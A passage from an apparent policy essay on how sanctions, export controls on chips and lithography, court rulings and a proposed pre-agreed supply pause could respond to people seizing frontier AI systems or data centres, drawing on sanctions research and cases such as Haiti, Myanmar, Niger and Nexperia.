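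Qatar Tribune's *Inflation forces Nigeriens to adapt what they eat* reported that imported food was still expensive almost a year after the sanctions ended, while local food was getting cheaper. By then the sanctions only partly explained the high prices, because Niger's own government was keeping the border with Benin closed.

### What the three cases suggest for seized AI

| | Haiti | Myanmar | Niger |
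|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | OAS appeal within days; binding UN measures after almost 21 months | Transfer stopped after three days; American order after nine | Sweeping measures after four days |
| Leakage | European oil, then Dominican smuggling | Other banks; disguised Iranian fuel | Trade with Mali and Burkina Faso |
| Harm to bystanders | Severe, over three years | Much less visible, and hard to separate from the war | Sharp, for about seven months |
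| Rulers' grip | Held until the invasion threat | Held, with costlier supplies | Held, and the junta could blame outsiders |
| Condition for lifting | Aristide's return, which happened | Steps towards democracy, which did not | Bazoum's return, which did not happen |

Speed mattered most when there were still assets to protect. Acting within days kept $1 billion from Myanmar's generals, but ECOWAS acted almost as quickly in Niger and still could not restore Bazoum to office. Money and model weights can both be moved within hours, so the first safeguard has to be in place before anyone has proved a seizure. A developer could require anyone copying weights in bulk to get approval from a colleague in another country, just as the New York bank held an unusual transfer for a further check.

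When outsiders cut off trade with a whole country, bystanders suffered most and the rulers did not leave any sooner. Niger's power cut suggests that cutting a country's electricity may not stop a seized data centre. A junta would decide who got the remaining power, and would probably put the data centre ahead of homes and clinics. Cutting only the line that feeds the site would avoid this, but a neighbouring country that supplies the national grid usually cannot do that.

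The sanctions also failed partly because they were meant to make coup leaders give up power. Officers who do so may face prison, so higher prices for fuel or food are unlikely to persuade them. Returning one data centre is a much smaller concession, and a junta might agree to it in exchange for chips or money it needs more. This would not apply if the junta used the data centre to watch its opponents or run its police, because losing it might endanger the regime. Another government might then have to offer the leaders a safe exit, as the United States did in Haiti, and would need something stronger than sanctions to make them accept.

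If outsiders do want to bargain, they should suspend a sanction only as the junta carries out its side of the deal. The Security Council instead gave Haiti's officers relief in return for signing an agreement. Outsiders should also keep to the conditions they have set. American officials now want Myanmar's help on scam centres and perhaps on minerals, and generals who can earn relief by helping have less reason to give up the power they seized.

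Of these cases, Myanmar's fuel trade is the most similar to a supply of AI chips, but an air force has to keep buying fuel, while a smuggled chip can run for years after one delivery. Investigators therefore get another chance to find the fuel supplier with each new tanker. But only a few companies make advanced chips, while many countries refine jet fuel. Governments enforcing controls on chips would have fewer suppliers to watch, but would need to catch more of the shipments before they arrived.

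## What large studies find about targeted sanctions and broad embargoes

Three other cases might have led to the opposite conclusion from Haiti, Myanmar and Niger. Researchers have compared much larger sets of sanctions since the 1980s, but the success rates they report for changing a target's behaviour range from about 5 percent to about a third. Much of that gap comes from differences in how they define success and how much of it they attribute to the sanctions.

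### One in three or one in twenty

The best-known count is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), from the Peterson Institute, an economics research centre in Washington. It covers 174 cases, from the blockade of Germany in 1914 to a threat against coup leaders in Ecuador in 2000. The researchers scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores. A product of 9 or more counts as a success. Sanctions that contributed substantially to a partly achieved goal can therefore count as a success (3 × 3), while those that added little to a complete victory count as a failure (4 × 2). In Haiti the officers' removal earned a 4, but the sanctions earned a 1 because they drove desperate migrants towards the United States, so the case counted as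 a failure.

Some cases had several targets or goals, so the study has 204 observations.

| Goal | Successes | Observations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change, such as freeing a prisoner | 22 | 43 | 51% |
| Change of regime or democratisation | 25 | 80 | 31% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 4 | 19 | 21% |
| Weakening a country's military | 9 | 29 | 31% |
| Other major change, such as giving up territory | 10 | 33 | 30% |
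| All goals | 70 | 204 | 34% |

The political scientist Robert Pape rechecked the study's second edition, which reported 40 successes in 115 cases, and accepted only five of them in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997). He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the other side's demands, the concession followed the sanctions or the threat of them, and no other explanation was more credible. Of the other 35 cases, he judged that force had decided 18, the target had made no meaningful concession in eight, six were trade disputes, and three could not be determined. He also dropped 30 unsuitable or duplicate cases from the total, which left five successes in 85 cases, or 6 percent.

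Rhodesia is the most important case Pape recoded. Britain and the UN imposed sanctions from 1965 on its white minority government, which gave way in 1979, and the Peterson study counted this as a success. Pape credited the guerrillas instead, because the government had contained them easily for ten years and sought a settlement only after they gained bases in Mozambique and more Soviet and Chinese aid. But the Peterson study estimated that the sanctions cost Rhodesia 13 percent of its gross national product (GNP), which left the government less to spend on fighting. The sanctions may well have helped without being decisive.

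Some of Pape's other corrections are hard to dispute. For example, the League of Nations did not impose economic sanctions on Greece in 1925, because its council chose a naval demonstration instead. He is less convincing when he attributes the British and French retreat in the Suez crisis of 1956 to a Soviet nuclear threat, because Britain was also running out of foreign currency and the United States was obstructing the loan Britain needed.

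Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of the Peterson authors, replied that the study had examined whether sanctions contributed to a result, not whether they caused it, according to the summary published with Pape's *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998). Baldwin, a political scientist, considered whether scholars and policymakers disagree about sanctions because they are talking about different things. Pape's question matters more to a government that hopes sanctions alone will make someone return what they seized, while Elliott's is more useful to one that is also sending police or soldiers.

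Pape left out strategic embargoes, which deny an adversary particular goods to slow its military progress, because they are not meant to change the adversary's mind. A ban on selling AI chips to anyone who unlawfully seized AI systems or computing power would be such an embargo, so the low success rate he found is not evidence against it. The closest category in the Peterson table is weakening a country's military, with a success rate of 31 percent, but that category includes both world wars, which were decided by fighting rather than sanctions.

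### Broad and narrow measures compared

Broad measures have a small advantage in the Peterson data. Governments that restricted finance, exports and imports together succeeded in 40 percent of cases, compared with 36 percent for financial measures alone and 25 percent for trade restrictions alone. Successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3 percent of GNP and failed ones cost 1.6 percent, excluding Iraq, whose losses were extreme.

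Pape found no significant link between cost and success after his recoding, and pointed out that Iraq had lost 48 percent of its GNP for over five years without giving in. But his data included only five successes, so they were unlikely to reveal a moderate effect. Drury (1998) reanalysed the Peterson data with a different statistical model in *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"* and found that most of the relationships he tested were not significant. The small differences between types of sanction are therefore weak grounds for choosing one over another.

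The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than 50 scholars and officials, studied only narrow sanctions. According to the Graduate Institute in Geneva, its sample covers all 23 country programmes of targeted UN sanctions between 1991 and 2014. The researchers split these into 63 episodes, starting a new one when the Security Council substantially changed the sanctions or their purpose. The consortium's codebook (2019) records details such as how many months the council took to act and whether a permanent member was directly involved. For each episode, the researchers judged whether the sanctions coerced the target, constrained it or signalled a rule.

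Biersteker and Bergeijk report that the sanctions coerced a change in behaviour only 10 percent of the time, but constrained or signalled 27 percent of the time. The 10 percent represents at most about six successes, so judging a few episodes differently could change the figure a lot. Success at signalling is hard to observe, because it depends on what other governments concluded. The sample contains no broad embargoes, so it cannot be used to determine whether they would have done better.

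### Cases that never enter the count

When a threat of sanctions works, the sanctions are never imposed, so a study of imposed sanctions misses that success. Suppose a government threatens sanctions in 100 disputes, and the other side gives way in 40. The government imposes sanctions in the remaining 60 and gets what it wants in 12. A researcher who counts only imposed sanctions will report a success rate of 20 percent, although threats and sanctions together worked in 52 of the 100 disputes.

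In 1975 and 1976, for example, the United States and Canada pressed South Korea to cancel its purchase of a French plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, and it did, at no cost to its economy. Pape counts this among his five successes. The Peterson researchers start each case with the first recorded threat, so they include some disputes like this, but nobody can count officials' private warnings or the seizures that potential thieves decided against. The opposite bias is also possible, because governments may not bother to threaten a target they expect to ignore them.

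Selection also distorts comparisons between broad and narrow measures. Governments often turn to an embargo after milder steps have failed, as the Security Council did in Haiti, so embargoes face more stubborn targets and look less effective than they are. But embargoes also accompany wars more often, which biases the comparison the other way. The true difference in effectiveness could therefore be much larger than the gap between 40 and 36 percent, in either direction.

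### Whether targeted sanctions hit their targets

Company accounts allow a more direct test. *The Sword and the Shield* (Ahn and Ludema, 2019) compares Russian firms under American and European sanctions from 2014 with similar firms that were not sanctioned. In a presentation of the paper, Ahn put the average losses at a quarter of operating revenue, half of asset value and a third of employees. Losses were larger in industries that relied on Western services. Because these figures measure the gap between the two groups, they overstate the damage if unsanctioned rivals picked up the lost customers, and understate it if the sanctions also scared off the rivals' foreign partners.

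Governments can shield the firms they care about with contracts, cheap loans or tax relief. Ahn and Ludema found that strategically important Russian firms did better under sanctions than others, which they take as a sign that the state was protecting them. They count this protection as an extra cost to the regime. Taxpayers may bear much of that cost while the owners lose little. In January 2015 Russia gave the contract for its bridge to Crimea to a company owned by Arkady Rotenberg, whom the United States had sanctioned ten months earlier.

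Two studies of Iran's stock market looked at the easing of sanctions. *On Target?* found that shares in firms owned by two political bodies with substantial influence over the nuclear programme reacted especially sharply to progress in the nuclear talks, which suggests that sanctions had been hurting those firms. But Ghasseminejad (2020) found that politically connected firms rose less than others when sanctions ended. The results may differ because the studies define connected firms differently, or because investors who had already bought on news of the talks had less reason to buy when the sanctions came off. Connected firms may also have lost less in the first place because the state had protected them.

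The effect of sanctions depends on suppliers' decisions as well as the target's. In *Navigating Targeted Sanctions*, Bai and Li (2026) treat an American listing as a choice for each company, with existing suppliers deciding whether to stay and others deciding whether to enter. A listing may therefore change who supplies the target without ending its supplies, especially when officials still grant licences.

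### When banks do more than the law requires

Overcompliance can give a narrow measure broad effects, and finance is particularly prone to it. As Hufbauer and colleagues explain, a trader can demand payment up front, while a lender must wait years for repayment and could lose the whole loan. Lenders and investors may therefore leave a country that merely looks risky, as appears to have happened in South Africa in the mid-1980s.

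The US Treasury cited Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau, as a money-laundering concern over the North Korean accounts it held. The bank and the Chinese authorities then froze the money themselves to protect their access to American markets, and returned it in April 2007 as part of the nuclear negotiations. The Treasury's notice about this single bank put more pressure on North Korea than the UN's ban on selling the country luxury goods.

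Avoiding all business with a country is often cheaper for a bank than checking each customer, and the number of checks has grown. *The human consequences of economic sanctions*, from CEPR, a Washington research centre critical of sanctions, reports that new American sanctions listings averaged 544 a year in Barack Obama's first term and 975 a year in Donald Trump's. In a 2026 letter, *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm*, the public-health researcher Reza Majdzadeh lists such overcompliance among the ways sanctions reach patients, along with delayed purchases and shortages of medicine. He recommends that monitors record refusals by banks and suppliers as they happen, because deaths appear in the statistics much later.

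### Leaders and democracy

Sanctions seem to make leaders' positions less secure. Nikolay Marinov's 2005 study of 136 countries over 51 years found that leaders under economic pressure were more likely to lose office. In 2015, Christian von Soest and Michael Wahman found that sanctions on authoritarian states between 1990 and 2010 were not generally associated with more democracy, but that those that governments imposed explicitly to promote it were. Those sanctions were also associated with more changes of leader and regime, although a new leader may be another general. These are correlations, and governments may choose to press for democracy where a regime is already weakening.

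The Peterson figure of 31 percent success for regime-change sanctions is a poor guide to restoring democracy, because it combines campaigns with opposite aims. It covers American campaigns against the elected presidents João Goulart of Brazil and Salvador Allende of Chile as well as later efforts to bring back elections. Among these regime-change cases, sanctions succeeded 78 percent of the time against democracies and 23 percent against autocracies.

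Guatemala in 1993 is the most encouraging case for stopping a usurper. President Jorge Serrano suspended the constitution in May and was out of office within about a week. Hufbauer and colleagues give American sanctions their highest score for contributing to that outcome. Business leaders and officers who stood to lose foreign trade and aid could still abandon Serrano, whereas a ruler in power for years has usually removed anyone likely to do so.

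### Deaths and lost income

*Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, *The Lancet Global Health*, 2025) gives the most ambitious estimate of deaths from sanctions. It attributes about 564,000 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021 to sanctions that the United States or the EU imposed without the UN, with an uncertainty range of 368,000 to 761,000. That is similar to some estimates of the total death toll of wars.

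One study used death rates by age in 152 countries from 1971 to 2021. Its main method compared each country's sanctioned years with its other years, adjusting for worldwide trends and differences in income, schooling, democracy and war. It also gave more weight to unsanctioned observations that resembled the sanctioned ones. Sanctions were associated with a rise in mortality of about 9 percent among children under five and about 2 percent among people aged 60 to 80.

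A crisis could cause both the sanctions and the deaths, so Rodríguez and colleagues checked whether deaths rose before economic sanctions began. They found no significant rise beforehand, then an increase in infant mortality of about 6 percent in the first three years and more than 10 percent after seven. A slow decline is therefore unlikely to explain the result. A sudden coup or crackdown is harder to rule out because it could start raising deaths at about the same time as the sanctions began.

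They address that problem with an instrumental variable, something that makes sanctions more likely but affects deaths in no other way. They chose the distance between a country's voting record at the UN General Assembly and those of the United States and Europe, because governments rarely sanction countries that usually side with them. But countries distant from the West may also receive less trade and investment, which could affect deaths by another route. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025) found evidence that alignment is linked to income per head. When sanctions were analysed alone, they were associated with income per head about 8 percent lower after three years. After accounting for a country's alignment with major powers, the estimated effect was 31 percent smaller and no longer statistically significant.

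This weakens the instrument but does not refute the mortality study, whose headline figure comes from its main method. Rodríguez and colleagues also report that most of their results held when they controlled for trade and economic policy. For sanctions imposed without the UN, however, the instrument gives significant results only for newborns and infants. The evidence that such sanctions kill young children is therefore stronger than the evidence for the total of 564,000.

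They found no significant effect from UN sanctions, though they warn that a real effect might not show up in their data. An earlier study by Gutmann and colleagues, which Majdzadeh cites, however, linked UN sanctions to a loss of 1.2 to 1.4 years of life expectancy. Majdzadeh notes that life expectancy in Iran shows no clear break that matches changes in sanctions. He suggests that families and the health system may have absorbed or delayed the harm, though with interrupted treatment and higher bills.

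Researchers also disagree about individual countries. Brookings' *Revisiting the evidence* argues that most of the fall in Venezuela's living standards came before the American financial sanctions of August 2017. Rodríguez (2026) replies to similar critics that the economy shrank by 6.7 percent a year in the four years before sanctions and 23.5 percent a year in the four years after. These critics answer that things would have been even worse if the earlier trend had continued. Rodríguez objects that they ignore the effect of oil prices. His figures make it hard to believe that sanctions had no effect, but they do not show how much of the later collapse would have happened without them.

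Even cutting aid can be deadly. A study of 88 aid suspensions between 1990 and 2019, described by Think Global Health, found that deaths of children under five rose by an average of 3.6 percent and deaths of mothers by 6.4 percent. Losses are also unequal within a country. Pape notes that in Rhodesia, black people's incomes fell under sanctions while white people's living standards rose.

### A seizer who needs few people and little trade

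Nearly all this evidence concerns national governments, and there is much less evidence on criminals. Hufbauer and colleagues think sanctions are unlikely to succeed where the two sides have little trade or finance between them, unless the demand is extremely modest. Someone running stolen model weights on machines they already have buys almost nothing, so a success rate of one-third is far too optimistic in that case. Marinov's result may not apply either if a ruler has used AI systems to replace the supporters who might desert.

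The results on Russian firms apply better to a captured company or data-centre operator, especially one that relies on foreign engineers and cloud services. But the average sanctioned firm kept three-quarters of its revenue and two-thirds of its staff, which would be enough to keep many data centres running. A single site is also much cheaper to shield from sanctions than a national bank or oil company.

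A trade embargo imposed over one captured data centre could harm bystanders as much as one imposed over a war, while putting less pressure on the people responsible. The harm depends on how many people live under the embargo, not on what the seizer needs. None of the mortality studies measures the effect of a ban on advanced chips on its own. Such a ban would probably cause far fewer deaths than restrictions on food, medicine or banking, although hospitals and researchers would lose computing power.

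Overcompliance could help a government here, because most of the few companies that sell advanced chips or rent them out in bulk would drop a suspicious customer before any law required it. Officials would need to tell the companies clearly which customers they could still lawfully serve.

When a seizer still needs other people, as with a captured AI company, the Guatemalan case suggests warning the engineers, bankers and hosting firms individually in the first few days, before they commit to helping.

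## A seizure inside a leading AI country: what outsiders could do

Washington would normally issue such warnings, because it has the strongest financial penalties and the widest controls on chips. But the seizers could be senior US officials. With help from a few executives, they might take over a leading developer's strongest unreleased model and the data centres that run it, then ignore court orders to give them back. A faction of Chinese leaders could likewise shut out the rest of the Communist Party leadership and take over the country's main AI companies. Either group would also control the offices that license exports and freeze assets, and could use them against foreigners who objected.

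### Why the home country's sanctions would fail

Congress deliberately limited the main American sanctions law to foreign matters. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* recounts how President Franklin Roosevelt closed every American bank for four days in 1933 under a law on trading with wartime enemies, although the country was at peace. Congress approved this three days later, and for decades presidents used the law to control things like consumer credit and gold hoarding. In 1977 Congress confined that law to wartime and passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for other emergencies. A Senate committee said the new act would give no authority over purely domestic transactions. The act's text, in OFAC's *International Emergency Economic Powers*, therefore requires both a foreign threat and a foreign interest in any property the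 president blocks.

If executives alone had seized the developer, a lawful president could argue that its foreign investors satisfied the property test. A foreign threat would be harder to show, but WilmerHale's *Limits of IEEPA's Designation Authority* (2025) explains that courts have generally refused to second-guess a declared emergency. It adds that the Treasury has frozen the funds of charities in Oregon and Ohio over alleged support for foreign terrorist groups. The charity cases each involved a foreign group, however, and a purely American plot would not. The president would do better with arrest warrants and a court order removing the executives. Export controls would not help much, because moving chips from Texas to Virginia is not an export.

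If the president led the seizure, nobody else could declare an emergency under the act. He could also use it against his opponents by claiming that a rival laboratory or a campaign group was working for a foreign power. Judges might eventually disagree, but that can achieve little. In the Oregon charity's case, the court found that the Treasury had violated the charity's right to due process but still ruled for the Treasury because the error had not changed the outcome. A company whose accounts were frozen could also run out of money before it won.

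China's export-control law and its law against foreign sanctions likewise deal mainly with exports and foreigners. The government could stop a rogue executive fairly easily by using the police or the Party's disciplinary body, but neither would work against a faction that controlled both.

### What courts, legislatures and regions could still do

American courts can still limit a president's emergency powers. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) reports that on 20 February 2026 the Court held that the 1977 act does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that judges should be sceptical when a president relies on an alleged emergency to take powers reserved for Congress, according to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026). The ruling came about a year after the first of those tariffs, and a similar delay would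 be too long after a seizure of AI systems. State courts might act faster on the narrower question of who a company's lawful directors are. OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware, whose Court of Chancery can decide that within weeks. Even if the seizers ignored the Delaware ruling, banks, cloud companies and engineers would know whose instructions they could safely refuse.

Congress could cut off money or impeach the president, but it cannot easily end an emergency. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let a majority of both houses end one without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled such votes unconstitutional in 1983, and Congress changed the law two years later. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Economic Sanctions* (2020) notes that ending an emergency now takes a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each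 house. By January 2024 presidents had declared 69 emergencies under the act, and none had ended without a president's assent.

South Korea's constitution gives its parliament a faster remedy. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, 190 members got inside and voted unanimously within three hours to end it. The constitution required him to comply, and he did before dawn. But the members could vote only because the soldiers were reluctant to use force against them. Forethought fears AI-controlled forces loyal to one person, which might not show such restraint.

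American states regulate electricity companies and have their own police and courts. A state could order a utility to disconnect a captured data centre, but many large sites have generators, and the president could send federal troops. States would probably be more useful for protecting employees who refused to cooperate and for gathering evidence that foreign governments could trust.

Chinese institutions are less independent. The National People's Congress can legally remove the president and ministers, but the Party decides how it votes and directs the courts. Provincial governments help data centres get land and power, but Beijing appoints their leaders. Resistance would have to come from within the Party or the army, and outsiders might not be able to tell which side was acting lawfully. In October 1976, four weeks after Mao Zedong's death, the premier and a senior marshal ordered the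 arrest of Mao's widow and three of her allies. The Politburo approved the arrests only afterwards, and foreign governments kept dealing with the winners.

### Chokepoints in other countries

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how a country can exert power through the hubs of a global network. In Woodward and Rogoyski's summary, a state that controls a hub can cut others off from the network (the chokepoint effect) or watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect). Farrell and Newman's examples were financial messaging and the internet, where the United States has most of the power, but several of the hubs for making AI chips are in smaller countries. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a few factories produce nearly all advanced AI chips, and that only a handful of companies supply the memory for these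 chips and the lithography machines that print their circuits.

| Lever | Who decides | How fast it acts | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch lithography machines | Dutch government, through export licences | Weeks to months for servicing; years for new machines | Future growth |
| Taiwanese chip production | Taiwan's economics ministry; the manufacturer TSMC can also refuse orders | Days for finished chips | Future growth |
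| South Korean memory | South Korea's trade ministry; SK Hynix and Samsung can also refuse orders | Weeks to months, depending on stocks | Future growth |
| Data centres on foreign soil | Host government | Hours to days | Today's computing power at those sites |
| Foreign bank accounts | EU governments together; Britain, Japan and Switzerland separately | Hours after a decision | Money, and so some future growth |
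| Foreign customers | Each company or government | Days to months | Income, and so some future growth |

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Refusing to sell new machines would take years to have an effect. Withholding ASML's engineers and spare parts would work faster, because chipmakers need them to keep existing machines running. Against an American seizer, a cutoff would mainly affect factories in the United States, but most American AI chips come from Taiwan. Washington could also retaliate, because ASML makes key parts of the machines' light source in San Diego. The Dutch have less left to withhold from a Chinese seizer, since they have never licensed an extreme-ultraviolet machine for China, but they could still stop servicing the older machines that Chinese chipmakers rely on.

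Taiwan could do more damage to an American seizer than any other country could, because TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's AI processors. Taiwan would also find it hardest to act, since it depends on American weapons to deter a Chinese attack. TSMC's factory in Arizona would remain within the seizer's reach, though the factory would eventually need Taiwanese engineers and supplies. A Chinese seizer would rely mainly on domestic factories and smuggling, because China already has little lawful access to TSMC's best production. Taiwan has required licences for exports to Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC since June 2025.

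AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of chips that feed them data quickly. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of it. The third big producer, Micron, is American but makes much of its supply in Taiwan and Japan. A South Korean export ban would sharply slow American production, but would stop it only if Taiwan and Japan joined. American rules have restricted China's access to this memory since December 2024, and Chinese companies are developing their own.

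Only the governments that host a seizer's overseas data centres could reduce its computing power immediately. They could order a site to disconnect from its American or Chinese parent, or cut its electricity. But Woodward and Rogoyski write that two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, and most of it is presumably inside their own borders. Disconnecting a site would also interrupt services to any local hospital or bank that used it. Putting the site under the lawful company's local managers would be better, if they could run it without the parent.

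Freezing bank accounts would put more pressure on China than on the United States. China has more than $3 trillion in foreign reserves, much of it in other countries' currencies. The United States issues the dollar and needs few reserves, so foreign governments would mostly be limited to freezing the leaders' personal money and some companies' accounts. The seizer could respond by shutting foreign banks out of the dollar system.

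If foreign customers left, an American developer would lose income, but the seizer could use the chips that had served them for its own work. A government could also replace the lost income from its national budget for a while. Chinese developers give away many of their strongest models as open weights, so boycotting those models would deprive a Chinese seizer of almost no income. Leaving would still protect foreign customers from surveillance, because whoever runs a hosted model can read what customers send to it.

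### How quickly others could catch up

Denying a seizer new chips can matter quickly because chip sales have grown so fast. Suppose the seizer's country has 75 of every 100 units of the world's AI computing power and receives nothing more. If quarterly chip sales have doubled every nine months, as Epoch AI estimated, the latest quarter's sales account for about 21 of the 100 units. Everyone else has 25 units and needs another 50 to catch up. Even if sales stopped growing, that would take only about 2.4 quarters, or seven months. If sales fell by half, it would take about 15 months.

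These figures are optimistic. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and someone who seized control in Washington could forbid it to supply anyone else. Taiwanese factories also use American machines and design software. Other countries would need buildings and electricity for perhaps three times as many chips as they have now. The calculation also fits China poorly, since China makes some of its own AI chips and has less access to foreign ones to lose.

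Having less computing power than the rest of the world would not disarm a seizer, which could still run its existing models on a small cluster. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of three to 60 each year, so a seizer with skilled researchers could keep improving its models on old chips. Cutting off supply would probably limit the number of copies a seizer could run and the size of its next models more than the abilities of its current ones.

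### Nexperia: supply cut off after a contested takeover

Nexperia, a Dutch-based company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips for cars and other electronics. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law to take powers over the company, citing serious governance problems and a risk that its chips would be unavailable in an emergency, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), he could stop or reverse company decisions he judged harmful, although the law gave little detail on when he could do so.

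In October, in a separate case, the Enterprise Chamber, a business court in Amsterdam, suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng, and moved all but one of Nexperia's shares to an administrator. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* stresses that Wingtech's subsidiary still owns the shares and has only lost its voting majority for now, and that the minister's order played no part in the decision. Wingtech describes the officials' plans for Nexperia as expropriation. So each side accuses the other of taking control wrongly, as the parties to a disputed AI seizure probably would.

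China then blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia finished there. This gave China strong leverage because about 80 percent of Nexperia's capacity for finished products was in mainland China, mostly at one site in Dongguan (S&P Global, 2025). The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reports that Honda had to halt production of some cars and that China lifted the ban after President Trump met Xi Jinping in late October. On 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order, calling China's steps to restore supply "a show of goodwill" in its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025).

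The Dutch minister had given way after seven weeks, but in February 2026 the court kept its measures in place and ordered an investigation. An independent court is harder to bargain with than a minister, which is a reason to put some measures against a seizer under judicial control. But the court could not make Nexperia's Chinese units obey. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026) reports that they stopped following instructions from headquarters in October 2025 and began approving Chinese suppliers of silicon wafers. In August 2026 a court in Dongguan froze Nexperia's shares in five Chinese subsidiaries for three years.

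On 11 November 2026 the Dutch court ordered Wingtech to withdraw parts of a Chinese lawsuit and stop obstructing Nexperia's business, with fines of up to €300 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) reports that Wingtech said the ruling has no legal effect in China. Nexperia has since sued Wingtech and Zhang for damages that Wingtech puts at $2 billion (The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*). Nexperia is also adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace what it lost in Dongguan.

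China's export ban worked within weeks because carmakers had few spare chips and no quick substitute. Both halves of Nexperia then started building replacements, which fits Woodward and Rogoyski's warning that coercion encourages exit. Advanced AI chips would be much harder to replace than Nexperia's, so a ban on them should stay effective for longer. But a seizer who already had millions of working processors would feel the effects much more slowly than a carmaker waiting for parts.

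### Objections and replies

The Dutch retreat supports the most obvious objection, that a seizer with a larger economy can retaliate until outsiders give up. The United States could withhold cloud services, aircraft parts or military protection, and China could restrict rare earths. Several countries acting together would be harder to punish than one, especially if they agreed to compensate whichever was hit first. But Taiwan would probably not risk its American protection over a disputed change of power in Washington, so no plan should depend on Taiwan taking part.

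EU sanctions require unanimity, so one government friendly to the seizers could block them. But the Netherlands can control exports of lithography machines under its own licensing rules, and the EU can take some measures without unanimity. In December 2025 it used emergency economic powers to keep about €210 billion of Russian central bank assets frozen indefinitely, although Hungary and Slovakia objected. Its anti-coercion law also lets a weighted majority approve measures against a country that uses trade to pressure EU members, but this can take months. Both powers would help the EU protect supplies and answer retaliation, though a new freeze on the seizers' own money might still need every member's agreement.

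Allies that rely on the seizer's AI may be afraid to act, since the June 2026 order to Anthropic showed how suddenly they could lose access. Governments could keep open-weight models in reserve and practise switching essential services to them. Developers could also store an encrypted copy of a model in an allied country, splitting the key between the lawful board and a court there. If someone seized the company, its remaining managers could restore service from abroad. Every extra copy gives thieves another target, so this makes more sense for models already in public use than for the most dangerous unreleased ones.

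Foreign governments may also disagree about whether a seizure has happened. A president might claim that an emergency law justified the takeover, and half the country might believe him. Outsiders should at first only pause supplies, then be guided by the rulings of independent local courts, as in other disputes over control. This gives them a fair test in the United States but less evidence to judge by in China, which has no independent courts.

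The hardest objection to answer is that the seizer may have won before sanctions begin. Forethought argues that a coup in the country leading AI development could eventually give the coup's leaders control over the rest of the world. If their AI systems could already defeat other countries' defences, a shortage of new chips would not stop them. Outside pressure can work only while a seizer still needs suppliers or fears losing a long contest, so supplier countries have to prepare before anyone becomes that powerful.

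### Agreeing on measures in advance

The Iran nuclear agreement of 2015 had a mechanism that would suit this purpose. If a party complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote, but not the return of the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism in August 2025, and the sanctions came back a month later. Russia and China could not veto this, but they refused to accept that it was lawful and did not help.

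The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and other willing suppliers could agree on a similar rule for AI chips, memory and chipmaking machines. They would pause new deliveries and servicing to a country for 30 days if an independent panel confirmed any of these events:

1. Officials or executives defy a final court order about who controls a frontier developer or its data centres.
2. Armed forces stop the legislature from meeting or, in a one-party state, detain members of the party body that chooses the leaders.
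3. Someone removes a developer's directors or security staff by force or threats.

The panel would have 72 hours to decide, and the pause would take effect unless a majority of members voted against it. They would have to vote to extend it beyond 30 days. Supplies would resume once the seizers had complied with the court order, let the legislature or party body meet freely, or restored the directors and staff. Members should exempt work needed to prevent fires or chemical leaks at chip factories, and should apply the same rule to themselves.

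A false alarm would cost suppliers some sales and delay lawful customers by up to a month. That is acceptable if false alarms are rare, but a rival power could try to cause one by spreading forged evidence. Requiring two independent sources, at least one from inside the country, would make this harder. A panel that waited for complete proof would never find that a seizure had happened, which is the problem the African Union has had with coups.

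Washington and Beijing would both press suppliers not to sign. Less conspicuously, ASML, TSMC and the memory makers could put the same conditions into their contracts, reserving the right to suspend deliveries if someone unlawfully took over a customer. Lenders often reserve a similar right to demand repayment when a borrower changes hands. Governments could promise to cover the companies' losses from using the clause. American export rules already let Washington pressure these suppliers, so the compensation would need to outweigh the threat of losing American parts.

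Someone planning a seizure who learned of either arrangement might stockpile chips and spare parts first. Suppliers would see the unusual orders before anyone else did. They could share their order figures with the panel and deliver in smaller batches to any buyer who could not explain an increase in orders.
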